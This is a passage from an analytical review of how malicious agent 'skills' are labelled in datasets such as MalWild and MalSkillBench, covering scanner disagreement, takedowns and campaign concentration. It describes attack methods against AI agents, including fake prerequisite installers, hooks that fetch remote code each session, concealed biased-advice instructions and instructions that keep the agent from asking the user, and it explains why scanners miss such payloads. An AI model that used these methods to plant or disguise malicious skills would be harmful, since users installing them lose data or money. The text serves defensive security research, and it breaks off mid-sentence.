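The two teams' reviewers also had different labels to choose from. The original reviewers could confirm a skill as malicious even if they thought it only probably was, while Yang and colleagues could choose "suspicious" when intent was unclear. The teams may therefore have judged some of the 28 suspicious or risky skills in much the same way but labelled them differently. The 34 skills labelled benign are a more serious conflict, because the original team found intentional abuse where Yang and colleagues found legitimate intent and no harmful behaviour.

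A single publisher produced 85 of MalWild's 157 skills from one template, impersonating a different brand in each. Yang and colleagues gave only 62 skills a label other than malicious, so if they treated the 85 alike, all 85 kept their malicious label, as did only 10 of the other 72. That would support the original team's judgement of this one campaign but leave most of the team's other findings unconfirmed. If they didn't treat the 85 alike, they gave different labels to skills with much the same text, perhaps because of brand-specific details. The paper doesn't list the changed labels, so readers can't tell which happened.

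MalSkillBench's labels for skills collected in the wild held up better, perhaps because some of those skills are easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues describe two that tell users to install a supposed helper program called "openclaw-agent", the same kind of fake prerequisite used in the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi had already analysed malware from that campaign, so reviewers have strong evidence even if the download has since disappeared.

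The re-review could only reduce the number of skills labeled malicious, because it covered only skills that already had that label. It can't show whether the original teams missed attacks among the skills they rejected. Reviewers who know that every skill they see has been called malicious may look harder for mistakes or defer to the original label. Mixing in skills that the original teams had rejected, without revealing which were which, would have reduced both problems.

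Yang and colleagues kept the original labels for constructed samples because the people who made those skills knew what they had put in them, but they found six errors while investigating attacks that scanners had missed. Four skills contained invisible characters but no identifiable attack, and two had no malicious content in the supplied files. This way of finding errors was biased towards labels that scanners agreed with, because a harmless skill mislabelled as malicious would have escaped notice if every scanner flagged it.

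For now, the 95 MalWild skills that both teams consider malicious are the safest positive examples. The other 62 need a third review by people who have the files and original logs but don't know either team's label. Until then, using the 34 skills as benign examples means trusting the less documented of the two reviews.

### Applying the definitions to difficult cases

The table applies the four definitions to four kinds of skill. The researchers discuss some of these cases themselves, and the other entries are inferences from their definitions.

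| Case | Liu and colleagues | Locate-and-Judge | *HarmfulSkillBench* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-testing tool | Benign | Dual-use | Harmful if its intended use breaks the policies | Benign or risky |
| API key sent to the service that issued it | Benign | Benign | Depends on what the skill is for | Benign |
| Setup step whose download is gone | Malicious if other evidence shows abuse | Malicious if it would harm the user | Depends on what the skill is for | Suspicious without other evidence |
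| Concealed bias in advice | Probably malicious | Malicious | Harmful if it spreads misinformation or gives unreviewed professional advice | Malicious |

A penetration tester uses the same techniques as an intruder, but with the permission of the system's owner. Reviewers can't tell from a skill's files whether its user has that permission. Liu and colleagues treated security-testing tools as benign, but *HarmfulSkillBench* puts tools for cyberattacks in its largest category, which has 1,134 skills. If a scanner is meant to protect the user who installs a skill, reviewers should ask whether the tool also harms that user, for example by sending test results to the skill's publisher.

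Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user. A scanner blocked it for sending an API key to an outside server, but the server belonged to the service that had issued the key, and programs normally log in this way. Such mistakes are common. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 1,016 of the 2,790 findings the researchers examined, and 47% of those 1,016 concerned normal use of a service. The skill would be malicious if it sent the key somewhere else or also collected keys for unrelated services. A useful label therefore records who issued the key and who received it, because "sends an API key" could describe either login or theft.

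A skill may tell the user to download and run a helper program from an address that no longer works. The program could have been malware or a legitimate tool whose developer stopped paying for the server. Yang and colleagues recommend that scanners treat a download nobody has inspected as uncertain, and that label suits this case too. Other evidence, such as a saved copy of the file or an address shared with a known malicious campaign, can justify a stronger label.

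Their own labels show how hard this rule is to apply. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init that sets up a hook, a command the agent runs automatically at certain moments. After one use of the skill, every later session fetches and runs remote code, even if the user never opens the skill again. Yang and colleagues count a scanner's failure to block project-init as a missed attack, so they must have labelled it malicious, but they don't report examining the code it fetches. The unusual persistence is a good reason for suspicion, but a developer could use a hook to keep a tool up to date. Guo and colleagues describe the remote code as attacker-controlled, which would justify the malicious label if a label record showed how they knew.

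A skill can mislead a user with biased advice without touching any files or passwords. In one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, a financial-analysis skill tells the agent to bias its company valuations. One scanner detected the instruction but classified it as only a compliance issue. In another case, a scanner classified instructions to favour one vendor as merely dishonest output. Yang and colleagues count both as missed attacks, which seems right if the user expects an independent assessment and the skill hides the bias. If the user invests money based on the advice, the harm could easily exceed that of a stolen password.

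A skill that recommends its publisher's own products need not count as malicious if users know who wrote it, because they can take the bias into account. Reviewers should therefore look for concealment and for conflict with the user's task. Forceful wording alone is a poor guide. Guo and colleagues describe a skill for building mobile apps that puts a mandatory response policy above its ordinary instructions. Whether that policy is an attack depends on what it makes the agent tell the user.

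Instructions not to consult the user raise the same problem. Liu and colleagues labelled a Slack skill malicious and note that it forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Yang and colleagues describe a benign skill that tells the agent not to ask for permission before the third phase of a task. The user has presumably already asked for that whole task. The malicious label for the Slack skill would be justified if the instruction kept the user from noticing an unwanted action, but would need other evidence if it only prevented interruptions during an automated job.

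### Evidence from outside the skill

Reviewers can sometimes judge intent better by looking at where a skill came from. Holzbauer and colleagues examined the GitHub repositories around skills that scanners had flagged as high-risk. They checked whether each skill's stated function matched the surrounding code and documentation, and considered the project's age, activity, size and popularity. They combined these factors into a score. A high score suggests that the flagged behaviour may be normal for that project. For example, a skill that reads credentials would be less likely to be judged malicious if it came from an established password manager's repository.

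Repository context helps with honest projects that look dangerous in isolation, but it can also make harmless skills look suspicious and malicious ones look legitimate. A new developer's repository is young and unpopular even if the skill is harmless. An attacker can copy a legitimate project and add a few lines, as in the MalWild presentation skill that secretly uploads the user's file, and most of the code would still match the skill's stated function. Repository context is best used as one piece of evidence alongside the flagged behaviour, and it doesn't help with skills published without a repository.

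### What a test loses without suspicious and risky skills

After the re-review, Yang and colleagues excluded the suspicious and risky skills because the scanners in their test don't explicitly distinguish these classes. They also excluded the cases labelled suspicious in another dataset, SkillTrustBench. This avoids marking a scanner wrong on a skill that the reviewers couldn't classify.

But the excluded skills are among those users most need advice about. They make up 54 of the 350 wild samples that the researchers reviewed, and a marketplace still has to decide whether to list them. Suppose a scanner catches all 95 of MalWild's confirmed malicious skills and passes all 28 excluded ones. Its reported recall on MalWild would be 100%, but its true recall would be 77% if the excluded skills all turned out to be malicious. Conversely, a scanner could block every risky skill on a marketplace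 without changing its reported false-positive rate.

Risky skills can also cause the same losses as malicious ones, as when a backup tool accidentally exposes a user's passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates malicious intent from capability exposure, the harm that a skill's access makes possible. It cites Koc and colleagues, who compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions and observed that a skill with benign content can still be risky if it grants too much authority. It also cites Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills would carry out a malicious action in at least one configuration. They searched for dangerous configurations, so their result doesn't mean that most popular skills are dangerous as users normally install them.

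A test can include suspicious and risky skills without labelling them malicious or benign. Researchers could report separately how often a scanner blocks them, without counting either blocking or allowing them as an error. They could also calculate recall and the false-positive rate twice, counting the suspicious skills first as malicious and then as benign, to show how much the uncertain labels affect the results. Some scanners already support finer comparisons. ClawHub's in-house scanner returns "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious", but Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" as a decision to block.

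### What a label record should hold

Most of these disputes would be easier to resolve if datasets published the reasons for each label. *MaliciousSkillBench* partly does this. It combines 182,699 records from other sources, assigns each record one of five intent labels, and stores the record's origin and the confidence in its label separately.

| Intent label | Records |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 8,779 |
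| Vulnerable | 1,451 |
| Harmful or dual-use | 139 |
| Benign | 142,490 |
| Uncertain | 29,840 |

When a source was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most conservative label it supported, so they labeled unclear scanner alerts uncertain. Uncertain records outnumber malicious ones by more than three to one. With only two labels, the researchers would have had to drop the uncertain records or guess how to label them.

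A record for a single skill needs more detail. The example below records a hypothetical spreadsheet skill that asks the user to install a helper program.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Hash of the package, with the date of collection |
| Evidence | The setup instruction, with its file and line number; a sandbox log showing the download attempt |
| Missing evidence | The server had stopped responding, so nobody examined the helper program |
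| Definition | Intent and harm grid |
| Label | Suspicious |
| Who could suffer harm | The installing user |
| Reviewers | A: suspicious; B: malicious; neither developed the detector that flagged the skill |
| Confidence | A: probable; B: uncertain |
| Changes | None since the first review |

Unless the skill's version is recorded with its label, nobody can tell whether two teams disagreed about the skill or examined different files. If missing evidence is recorded too, later researchers know what to look for. Someone who recovers a missing helper program from another collection and finds malware in it can then change the label and explain why.

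Reviewers' original verdicts should stay in the record even after the reviewers agree on a final label. These verdicts show which skills were difficult to classify and let others calculate agreement for themselves. They would also help explain the conflict over MalWild if, for example, most of the 34 skills that Yang and colleagues called benign had received only "probable" ratings in the first review. Liu and colleagues list attack types, severity and whether a marketplace removed the skill among the annotations in their released dataset, but not the two reviewers' confidence ratings.

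## Scanner verdicts and takedowns as labels

Two people reviewed 762 skills by hand to produce MalWild's 157 labels. Marketplaces publish scanner verdicts for thousands of skills, and a crawler can save the verdicts along with the files. Researchers who need many labelled examples are therefore tempted to label every flagged skill malicious and every other skill benign.

In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) used ClawHub's verdicts as labels. They collected 26,502 skills published on ClawHub by 18 March 2026 and found that more than 30% were labelled suspicious or malicious. From the skills with a label and enough content, they built a set of 11,010, half of them labelled suspicious. They then trained 12 classifiers to predict the label from information available when a publisher submits a skill, such as its documentation and code. The best classifier, a logistic regression,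 predicted 72.6% of the labels correctly on 2,202 test skills, where guessing would get about 50%.

That accuracy shows how well the classifier predicts ClawHub's labels, not how well it finds attacks. Most of the labels came from VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines, or from a language model acting as a judge. A classifier that reproduced every label would also reproduce every mistake in them. Hu and colleagues found that the language model cleared about 20% of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged. They also observed that many of the publishers with the most flagged skills are companies with no malicious purpose, whose skills do complicated or inherently risky work. Only about 600 of the more than 9,000 suspicious skills had a label for the specific kind of risk, so the data offer little help in separating attacks from legitimate but risky tools.

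Labels like these can also lead to wrong conclusions about attackers. When the researchers removed each skill's short summary from the input, accuracy rose by 0.22 percentage points, and they suggest that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries meant to mislead classifiers. But the difference is about five of the 2,202 test skills (calculated), which could easily be chance, and a "suspicious" label doesn't show that a publisher meant to mislead anyone.

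### How much flag rates vary

Holzbauer and colleagues report that marketplace scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. In the abstract, they say the flagged ClawHub skills were marked malicious, but in the body of the paper they call the flagged skills on all three marketplaces suspicious.

The marketplaces used different scanners. ClawHub relied on VirusTotal and its own scanner, Skills.sh on three outside companies, and SkillsDirectory on more than 50 fixed rules. To compare ClawHub and Skills.sh on equal terms, the researchers also ran Cisco's Skill Scanner and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 on skills from both. GPT-5.3 answered a questionnaire about 25 features of each skill. The ratios below are calculated.

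| Source of the verdict | ClawHub | Skills.sh | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace's own scanners | 46.8% | 23.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 questionnaire | 38.8% | 27.3% | 1.4 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% | 1.2 |

ClawHub has the higher rate in every row, perhaps because more of its skills contain scripts. But the gap is much smaller when the same tool examines both marketplaces, so a good part of it comes from the choice of scanner. Comparing the marketplaces by their own verdicts would make ClawHub look twice as dangerous as Skills.sh.

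The share of skills a scanner flags also depends on how severe a finding must be to count as a flag. Yang and colleagues collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes from two scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for more than 83,000 skills each. SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of skills, and at least one of high severity for 50.4%. For AI-Infra-Guard, the figures were 55.2% and 28.0%. SkillSpector's final recommendation was not to install 45.8% of the skills, or roughly 38,700 (calculated).

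Researchers must also decide whether to count "suspicious" skills as malicious. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published verdicts for 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. ClawScan, the marketplace's automated reviewer, had rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Counting both suspicious and malicious skills as positive gives 25,710 skills, about 125 times the 206 rated malicious. The researchers describe "suspicious" as a recommendation to review a skill before trusting it, not as a label for abuse. The positive half of Hu and colleagues' dataset consists of skills rated "suspicious", although ClawHub's checks changed between the two studies' crawls.

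Even the same scanner's flag rate on the same marketplace can change a lot. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data from early 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result, but in the May snapshot it flagged only 8.0%. ClawHub was several times larger by then, and the two teams may have counted different VirusTotal statuses as flags. Without the scanner's version and the date of each scan, a later researcher can't tell which explanation is right.

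### What scanner disagreement shows

Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners for each skill. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in the bundled files. A static analyzer searches text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. The researchers counted a scanner's result as positive if it rated the skill suspicious or malicious.

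At least one scanner was positive for 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner was. All three were positive for just 468 skills, 0.69% of the whole collection. To measure how far two scanners overlap, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of skills that both flag by the number that either flags:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

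They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The second and fourth columns of the table are calculated from their counts. The "highest possible" index is the value the pair would reach if the less selective scanner also flagged every skill that the more selective one flagged.

| Pair | Skills both flag | Jaccard index | Highest possible | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 0.065 | 0.85 | 0.054 |
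| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 0.094 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.082 |

SkillSpector's overlap with the other scanners is low partly because it flags so many skills. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, against 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis, so its overlap with either could never be large, even though it flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. It also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. The first row is better evidence of disagreement, because VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills but share only 586, when chance alone would produce about 344.

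Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because each one examines a different part of the problem, not because they are faulty. They may well be right, but they have an interest in this conclusion because they work for either the OpenClaw Foundation, whose marketplace they studied, or NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Low overlap could mean that the scanners find different attacks or that they make different mistakes, and distinguishing the two requires human labels. The researchers say their collection includes skills that people have verified as malicious, but they left those labels out of the first release. They call the published verdicts a "silver standard", meaning automated labels that nobody has checked by hand.

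ClawScan's final verdicts can't answer the question either, since ClawScan reads the three scanners' results before it decides. Of the 206 skills it judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. The researchers infer that the two tools detect different dangers, but the same pattern would appear if ClawScan gave VirusTotal's results more weight. The count also treats missing results as negative, so some of the 192 skills that SkillSpector didn't flag may never have had a completed SkillSpector scan. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SkillSpector caught at least half of the malicious skills in every configuration, so 14 of 206 looks surprisingly low.

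A skill with a malicious verdict doesn't always attack its user. One of the 206 skills automates a web browser and openly advertises ways to get past the checks websites use to block bots. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it, but its user gets what the description promises. A researcher collecting attacks on users would need to exclude it.

Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on Skills.sh, where five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how the number of positive labels depends on how many scanners must agree.

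| Scanners that must flag a skill | Skills labelled malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

Requiring scanners to agree removes flags caused by one scanner's peculiar rules, but scanners can share a mistake. The requirement also favours attacks that are easy to recognise. Each of the five scanners would have perfect recall on a test set made up of only the 33 skills that all five flagged.

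Koc and colleagues suggest using each scanner as one source of weak supervision. A statistical model would estimate how reliable each source is and combine the sources into a probability for each skill, and a smaller set of human labels would be used to measure how far off those probabilities are. The model has to account for sources that depend on one another, because counting ClawScan as a fourth vote, for example, would count the same evidence twice.

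### How many flags survive a look at the repository

Holzbauer and colleagues applied their repository-context score to skills that scanners had flagged. They started with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated the skill as a serious risk. They excluded ClawHub, which has no surrounding repositories, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. From the rest they drew a random sample of 3,000, of which they could analyse 2,887. Only 15 of these (0.52%) were in repositories that the analysis rated as suspicious.

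The 15 cases include only skills that fit the surrounding code, sit in a suspicious-looking repository, and aren't security tools. A malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project would not be among them, so the remaining 99.5% can't all be assumed to be false alarms. Another 121 skills (4.2%) had a low overall score because they fitted their repositories poorly or the repositories were immature, and the researchers did not investigate whether any of those were attacks. The sample contains no ClawHub skills, so it can't be used to assess the 46.8% flag rate there.

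The method was unlikely to find a well-hidden attack. To save money, the researchers gave the language model at most 200 lines from the SKILL.md and README files, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. About a third of the repositories contained no code to compare with the skill. The score for a repository's age, activity and popularity helped little, because repositories with flagged skills looked much like a random selection of other skill repositories.

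Two researchers checked 20 repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. Because the sample was so small, up to about 15% of the repositories it was drawn from could still be malicious at 95% confidence (calculated). The researchers had no labelled set of malicious repositories, so they could not test whether their score could be used to detect them.

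The score also depends on which repository a skill is in. For 354 skills that appeared in more than one repository, the highest and lowest codebase scores typically differed by 15 points, on a measure that averaged 65. People copy skills freely, so a label that relies on repository context has to record which copy it describes.

The study is still a good reason to doubt that flags are reliable labels. Even when two tools agreed that a skill was a serious risk, most of the repositories had documentation and code on a related subject, and very few showed signs of malice. A researcher who labelled all 2,887 as malicious would probably be wrong about most of them, though the exact number can't be determined from the study.

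### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues looked at up to three findings for each benign skill that a scanner had wrongly blocked, 2,790 findings in all.

| Subject of the finding | Share | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials or local data | 36% | Treating an ordinary login as theft |
| Code that might be exploitable | 19% | Flagging a command whose input no outsider controls |
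| Mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | Treating poor documentation as deception |
| Text that resembles an injected instruction | 10% | Treating a normal step in a task as an attack |
| Installers and remote code | 9% | Treating an ordinary installation as an attack |
| Content the scanner couldn't inspect | 6% | Treating missing information as evidence of malice |
| Other | 7% | Treating a policy concern or an outdated component as malware |

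In 40% of the findings about injected instructions, the scanner was wrong because a rule had matched a word such as "system" or "policy" that was used in an unrelated sense. In 45% of the findings about exploitable code, the scanner had misinterpreted the text, for instance by treating a documentation example as a command that the skill would run.

Scanners repeatedly flag benign skills that read credentials, so a classifier trained on their verdicts learns to treat reading credentials as a sign of malice. If its test labels come from the same scanners, those mistakes will count as correct. Random false flags would do less harm, because a classifier trained on enough flags could still learn what real attacks have in common.

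Scanners also make different mistakes. SkillSpector with a language model has a separate step that compares a skill's description with its behaviour. Mismatches between the two made up 40% of the findings examined for this scanner, but 4% of those for AI-Infra-Guard (calculated). A collection labelled by SkillSpector would therefore contain many skills whose main fault is incomplete documentation.

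Scanners that used only fixed rules missed attacks mostly because they failed to detect the payload, the part of a skill that carries out the attack. When scanners with a language model missed an attack, they had usually detected the payload but let the skill through anyway. This happened in 64% of the misses by Cisco's scanner, 70% for SkillSpector, 88% for AI-Infra-Guard and 90% for skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review. The SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard figures are calculated. Each percentage pools runs with three language models, so one skill can count several times.

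Some of these scanners found the attack but rated it too low to block the skill. Others dismissed it during a later review. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter together dismissed 475 payloads, 182 of them (38%) because the skill contained no working code for the attack. That reasoning overlooks attacks made only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed another 120 payloads as problems outside its scope, such as content or policy violations.

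A scanner's detailed findings can be more useful to a researcher than its verdict. Someone who saves only the word "pass" could lose a note that the skill sends customer records to an unknown server. But a finding doesn't prove an attack. One rule-based scanner flagged undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. Findings are best used to decide which lines a human reviewer should read first.

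### Verdicts that change from run to run

A scanner that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same files because the model's output is partly random. Yang and colleagues ran four such scanners three times each with the same settings. On MalWild, they used the 129 skills that their re-review had labelled malicious or benign.

| Scanner | MalWild skills with a changed verdict |
|---|---|
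| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 16.3% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% |

The last two figures are close to what coin tosses would give. If a scanner flags a skill with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that three runs do not all agree is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

This peaks at 75% when $p$ is one half. If a researcher labeled each of these skills with a single AI-Infra-Guard verdict, another run could change many of the labels.

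The scanners' overall scores hid most of this variation between runs. F1 on MalWild had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across SkillSpector's three runs and 0.06 across AI-Infra-Guard's. A scanner can miss different skills each time and still miss about the same number, so a stable F1 doesn't show that its individual verdicts are reliable enough to use as labels.

MalWild is a hard test because all its benign skills looked malicious to an earlier team. In repeated runs on five sets of constructed samples, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict for 11% to 24% of skills, and SkillSpector for 12% to 39%. The repeated runs used only one language model, Qwen3.6, to limit costs. Its reasoning mode was switched off for AI-Infra-Guard because each audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds. The scanners on ClawHub may give steadier verdicts with other models. Cisco's documentation reports changed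 verdicts for 14% of skills over five runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

When a scanner's verdicts vary between runs, researchers can reduce the problem by running it several times and recording how often it flags each skill. A skill flagged in two runs out of three is a good candidate for human review. Repetition won't correct a scanner that makes the same mistake every time, such as flagging ordinary logins.

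### Takedown as evidence

When a marketplace removes a skill, someone with authority over the site seems to have confirmed that it was malicious. Liu and colleagues argue that removals independently validate their labels for MalWild, since the marketplaces removed all 157 skills the team reported. They also point out that marketplace operators can see user reports, download logs and a publisher's history, which outside researchers can't.

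Yang and colleagues later judged 34 of those 157 skills to be benign. One way to see what the removals add is to ask how much more likely a marketplace is to remove a reported skill if it is malicious than if it is benign:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{malicious and reported})}{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{benign and reported})}$$

Removal would be good evidence that a skill is malicious if marketplaces removed malicious skills at a much higher rate than benign ones. Under Yang and colleagues' labels, the marketplaces removed all 95 malicious skills and all 34 benign ones, so the ratio of the two rates is exactly 1. Their later review may be wrong about some of the 34, but because the marketplaces removed every skill on the list, removal can't be used to decide which team is right about any particular skill.

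A marketplace might remove every skill on such a list for ordinary reasons. Keeping a malicious skill online could harm users and the site's reputation, while removing a harmless one has little effect on the marketplace. Maintainers also have good reason to trust a detailed report from security researchers. Liu and colleagues say that the maintainers reviewed each skill independently, but they do not describe how. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that neither site has central governance or vetting.

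The 157 removals may also reflect far fewer than 157 decisions. A maintainer could have removed one publisher's 85 skills all at once, either after recognising the template behind them or by removing the publisher's whole account. And a skill may disappear without anyone judging it, because developers reorganise and delete their own projects.

Removal after a report shows that the skill had been available and that the marketplace considered the report credible enough to act on. The removal date also puts an upper limit on how long users were exposed. Removal would be much stronger evidence of malice if the marketplace published its reasons or acted before any report arrived. Researchers could also ask maintainers to judge a private list that mixes suspected skills with ordinary ones, without revealing which are which. This would test whether maintainers can tell them apart and would avoid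 publicly accusing honest developers.

### Malicious skills that stay online

The opposite error is to treat a skill as benign because a marketplace has passed it or left it online. OpenClaw did not delete the five unblocked skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub, or ban the publishers' accounts, until Unit 42 reported them.

Two of the skills offered help with a financial charting service and led Mac users to software that steals information. They reused the fake prerequisite from the ClawHavoc campaign, but with new servers and a different program. As of mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them and had no verdict on the other. Koi had publicly described that kind of prerequisite three months earlier, so the audit failed to recognise a known attack.

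A third skill hid its malicious content from scanners. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal rated it clean. Three of the scanners that Yang and colleagues tested also missed it because they never examined the file that contained the attack. A clean verdict may therefore mean only that the scanner skipped part of the package.

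The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice and steered users towards products that paid its publisher a commission. The other drew users' agents into a cryptocurrency scheme designed to profit its operator at the expense of later buyers. Antivirus engines have little to detect in such skills, so a collection that labels skills benign because their scans are clean is especially likely to mislabel these attacks.

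Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't be turned into an error rate. Its parent company also sells protection against these threats. But the skill that JFrog had disclosed shows that a malicious skill may stay up for two months even after a public warning. A researcher who crawled ClawHub during that time would have found that skill still available for download.

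## What wild collections contain

The five malicious skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub included at least four kinds of attack. Researchers test scanners on much larger collections, but a few publishers supplied most of the samples in them. The two main collections are the wild part of MalSkillBench, with 703 skills, and MalWild, with 157.

### Fake prerequisites in MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues report that 607 of their 703 wild skills (86.3%) use a fake prerequisite, the trick used in the ClawHavoc campaign. Many of these name a variant of openclaw-agent, a supposed helper program. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%). The other 48 accounts published 134, fewer than three each on average.

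A scanner that recognised only fake prerequisites would therefore have a recall of

$$\frac{607}{703} = 86.3\%$$

on this set, even though it would miss all 96 of the other skills.

In the set, 247 skills (35%) target cryptocurrency, and a single account published 78% of those. More than half of the 247 collect keys or credentials directly, but the researchers labelled only 33 skills in the whole set as credential theft. They labelled 609 as malware delivery, which describes how an attack reaches the computer, not what it steals. Counting credential theft from these labels therefore gives far too low a number.

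The researchers' collection method probably exaggerates the concentration. They began with skills named in public threat reports and then gathered others by the same accounts, so a publisher with one skill in the set was likely to have more. But Zhao and colleagues searched a whole snapshot of ClawHub without starting from known accounts, and two accounts still supplied 552 of the 627 malicious skills they found. Attacks on ClawHub therefore do seem to be heavily concentrated among a few accounts.

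### The brand template in MalWild

The publisher that imitated a different brand in each of 85 skills supplied 54% of MalWild. Liu and colleagues found brands from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. (Guo and colleagues count 86 such skills in the same data.)

All 85 skills share 26 lines. The skills include an assurance that users' credentials are never transmitted, but a setup command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The publisher adapted the parts a user might notice to each brand but mostly reused the text that manipulates the agent. Only 13% of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled as behaviour manipulation had brand-specific wording, compared with 80% of those that involved sending data to an outside server.

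This publisher also affects comparisons between marketplaces. Liu and colleagues' crawl found that 0.19% of skills on SkillsMP were malicious, compared with 0.08% on skills.rest. The publisher's code in the dataset places it on SkillsMP, and without its 85 skills, the rate there falls to 0.07% (calculated).

| | MalSkillBench, wild part | MalWild |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 703 | 157 |
| Starting point | Public reports of attacks on ClawHub | Crawl of skills.rest and SkillsMP |
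| Largest sources | Two accounts with 569 skills | One publisher with 85 skills |
| Most common method | Fake prerequisite | Brand imitation with a command that runs a remote script |

### Exact copies

Before testing scanners, Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from six datasets. They fingerprinted each skill using its files' contents and their paths within the skill folder. They left out marketplace metadata, so two uploads of the same files under different listings would get the same fingerprint.

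| Wild samples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 703 | 193 |
| SkillTrustBench | 37 | 2 |
| MalWild | 157 | 157 |

The 703 skills in MalSkillBench include an average of about 3.6 copies of each distinct package. Some listing names, such as "lost-bitcoin-10lil", end in what looks like a random string, which suggests that attackers uploaded packages repeatedly under slightly different names.

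Yang and colleagues compared skills across all six datasets when they cut SkillTrustBench from 37 wild skills to two, so they may have removed many of the 35 because another dataset already had them. This result shows that SkillTrustBench adds almost no new wild samples to the others, but not that its 37 skills were nearly all copies of one another.

Removing copies could greatly change the recall of the scanner that recognises only fake prerequisites. Only 96 of the original skills lacked a fake prerequisite, so at most 96 of the 193 remaining packages can lack one. The scanner's recall on the smaller set would therefore be at least 50%, but it could be far below the original 86.3% (calculated). The exact figure depends on how many copies each kind of attack had, which neither paper reports.

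MalWild stayed at 157 skills after exact-match deduplication, even though 85 of them come from one template. Changing a brand name changes a file's fingerprint, so exact matching treats all 85 as different.

Whether to remove copies depends on the research question. Someone estimating how many users an attack might reach should count every listing, since a fake Spotify skill and a fake DocuSign skill attract different people. Someone measuring whether a scanner recognises different attacks should count copies of the same attack as one test.

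### Near copies and campaigns

A common way to find near copies is to split each file into overlapping runs of a few words and calculate the share of runs that two files have in common. Replacing brand names with a placeholder first would make the 85 imitations look even more alike. The researcher then has to choose how similar two skills must be to belong to the same group.

A malicious skill can be nearly identical to a legitimate one when an attacker copies someone else's work. MalWild's presentation skill, which secretly uploads the user's file, has 487 lines, and the legitimate skill it copies has 484. Liu and colleagues measured their similarity at 98.3%. A tool that removes near copies from a mixed collection might discard the malicious skill as a duplicate. Grouping malicious and benign skills separately avoids this, as does inspecting the lines that differ.

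Grouping by publisher can connect skills whose text has little in common. One MalWild publisher offered two skills that Liu and colleagues consider complementary. One removes traces of activity, and the other downloads further code only under certain conditions, such as outside working hours or on a company's production server. Grouping by publisher can miss such connections if an attacker opens several accounts.

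Publisher accounts whose skills send data to the same private server probably belong to one operator. Liu and colleagues describe a family of workflow skills from three publishers that use the same npm packages and related infrastructure. Shared packages are weaker evidence of a common operator than a private server, because unrelated developers can use the same public package.

Combining these methods finds more connections than using any one alone, but each link needs checking. If skill A shares a publisher with B, and B shares a common package with C, automatic grouping puts all three in one campaign even if A and C are unrelated.

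Separate audits can also find the same attackers. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identifies 49 as likely malicious and names five examples, three of which came from two publishers. The same two publishers supplied five of the eight malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported as still available at publication. Pooling the two audits would add far fewer independent attackers than samples.

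### The effective number of sources

The number of publishers in a collection can give a false impression of its variety. If one publisher supplied 99 skills and another supplied one, the collection has two sources but mostly represents the first. The effective number of sources accounts for this by using each source's share of the skills, $p_i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum is the chance that two skills drawn at random come from the same source, if the first is put back before the second draw. Ten sources of equal size give an effective number of 10. The effective number falls as a few sources account for a larger share of the skills.

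For MalWild, suppose that each of the 72 skills outside the brand template came from a separate source. The effective number is then

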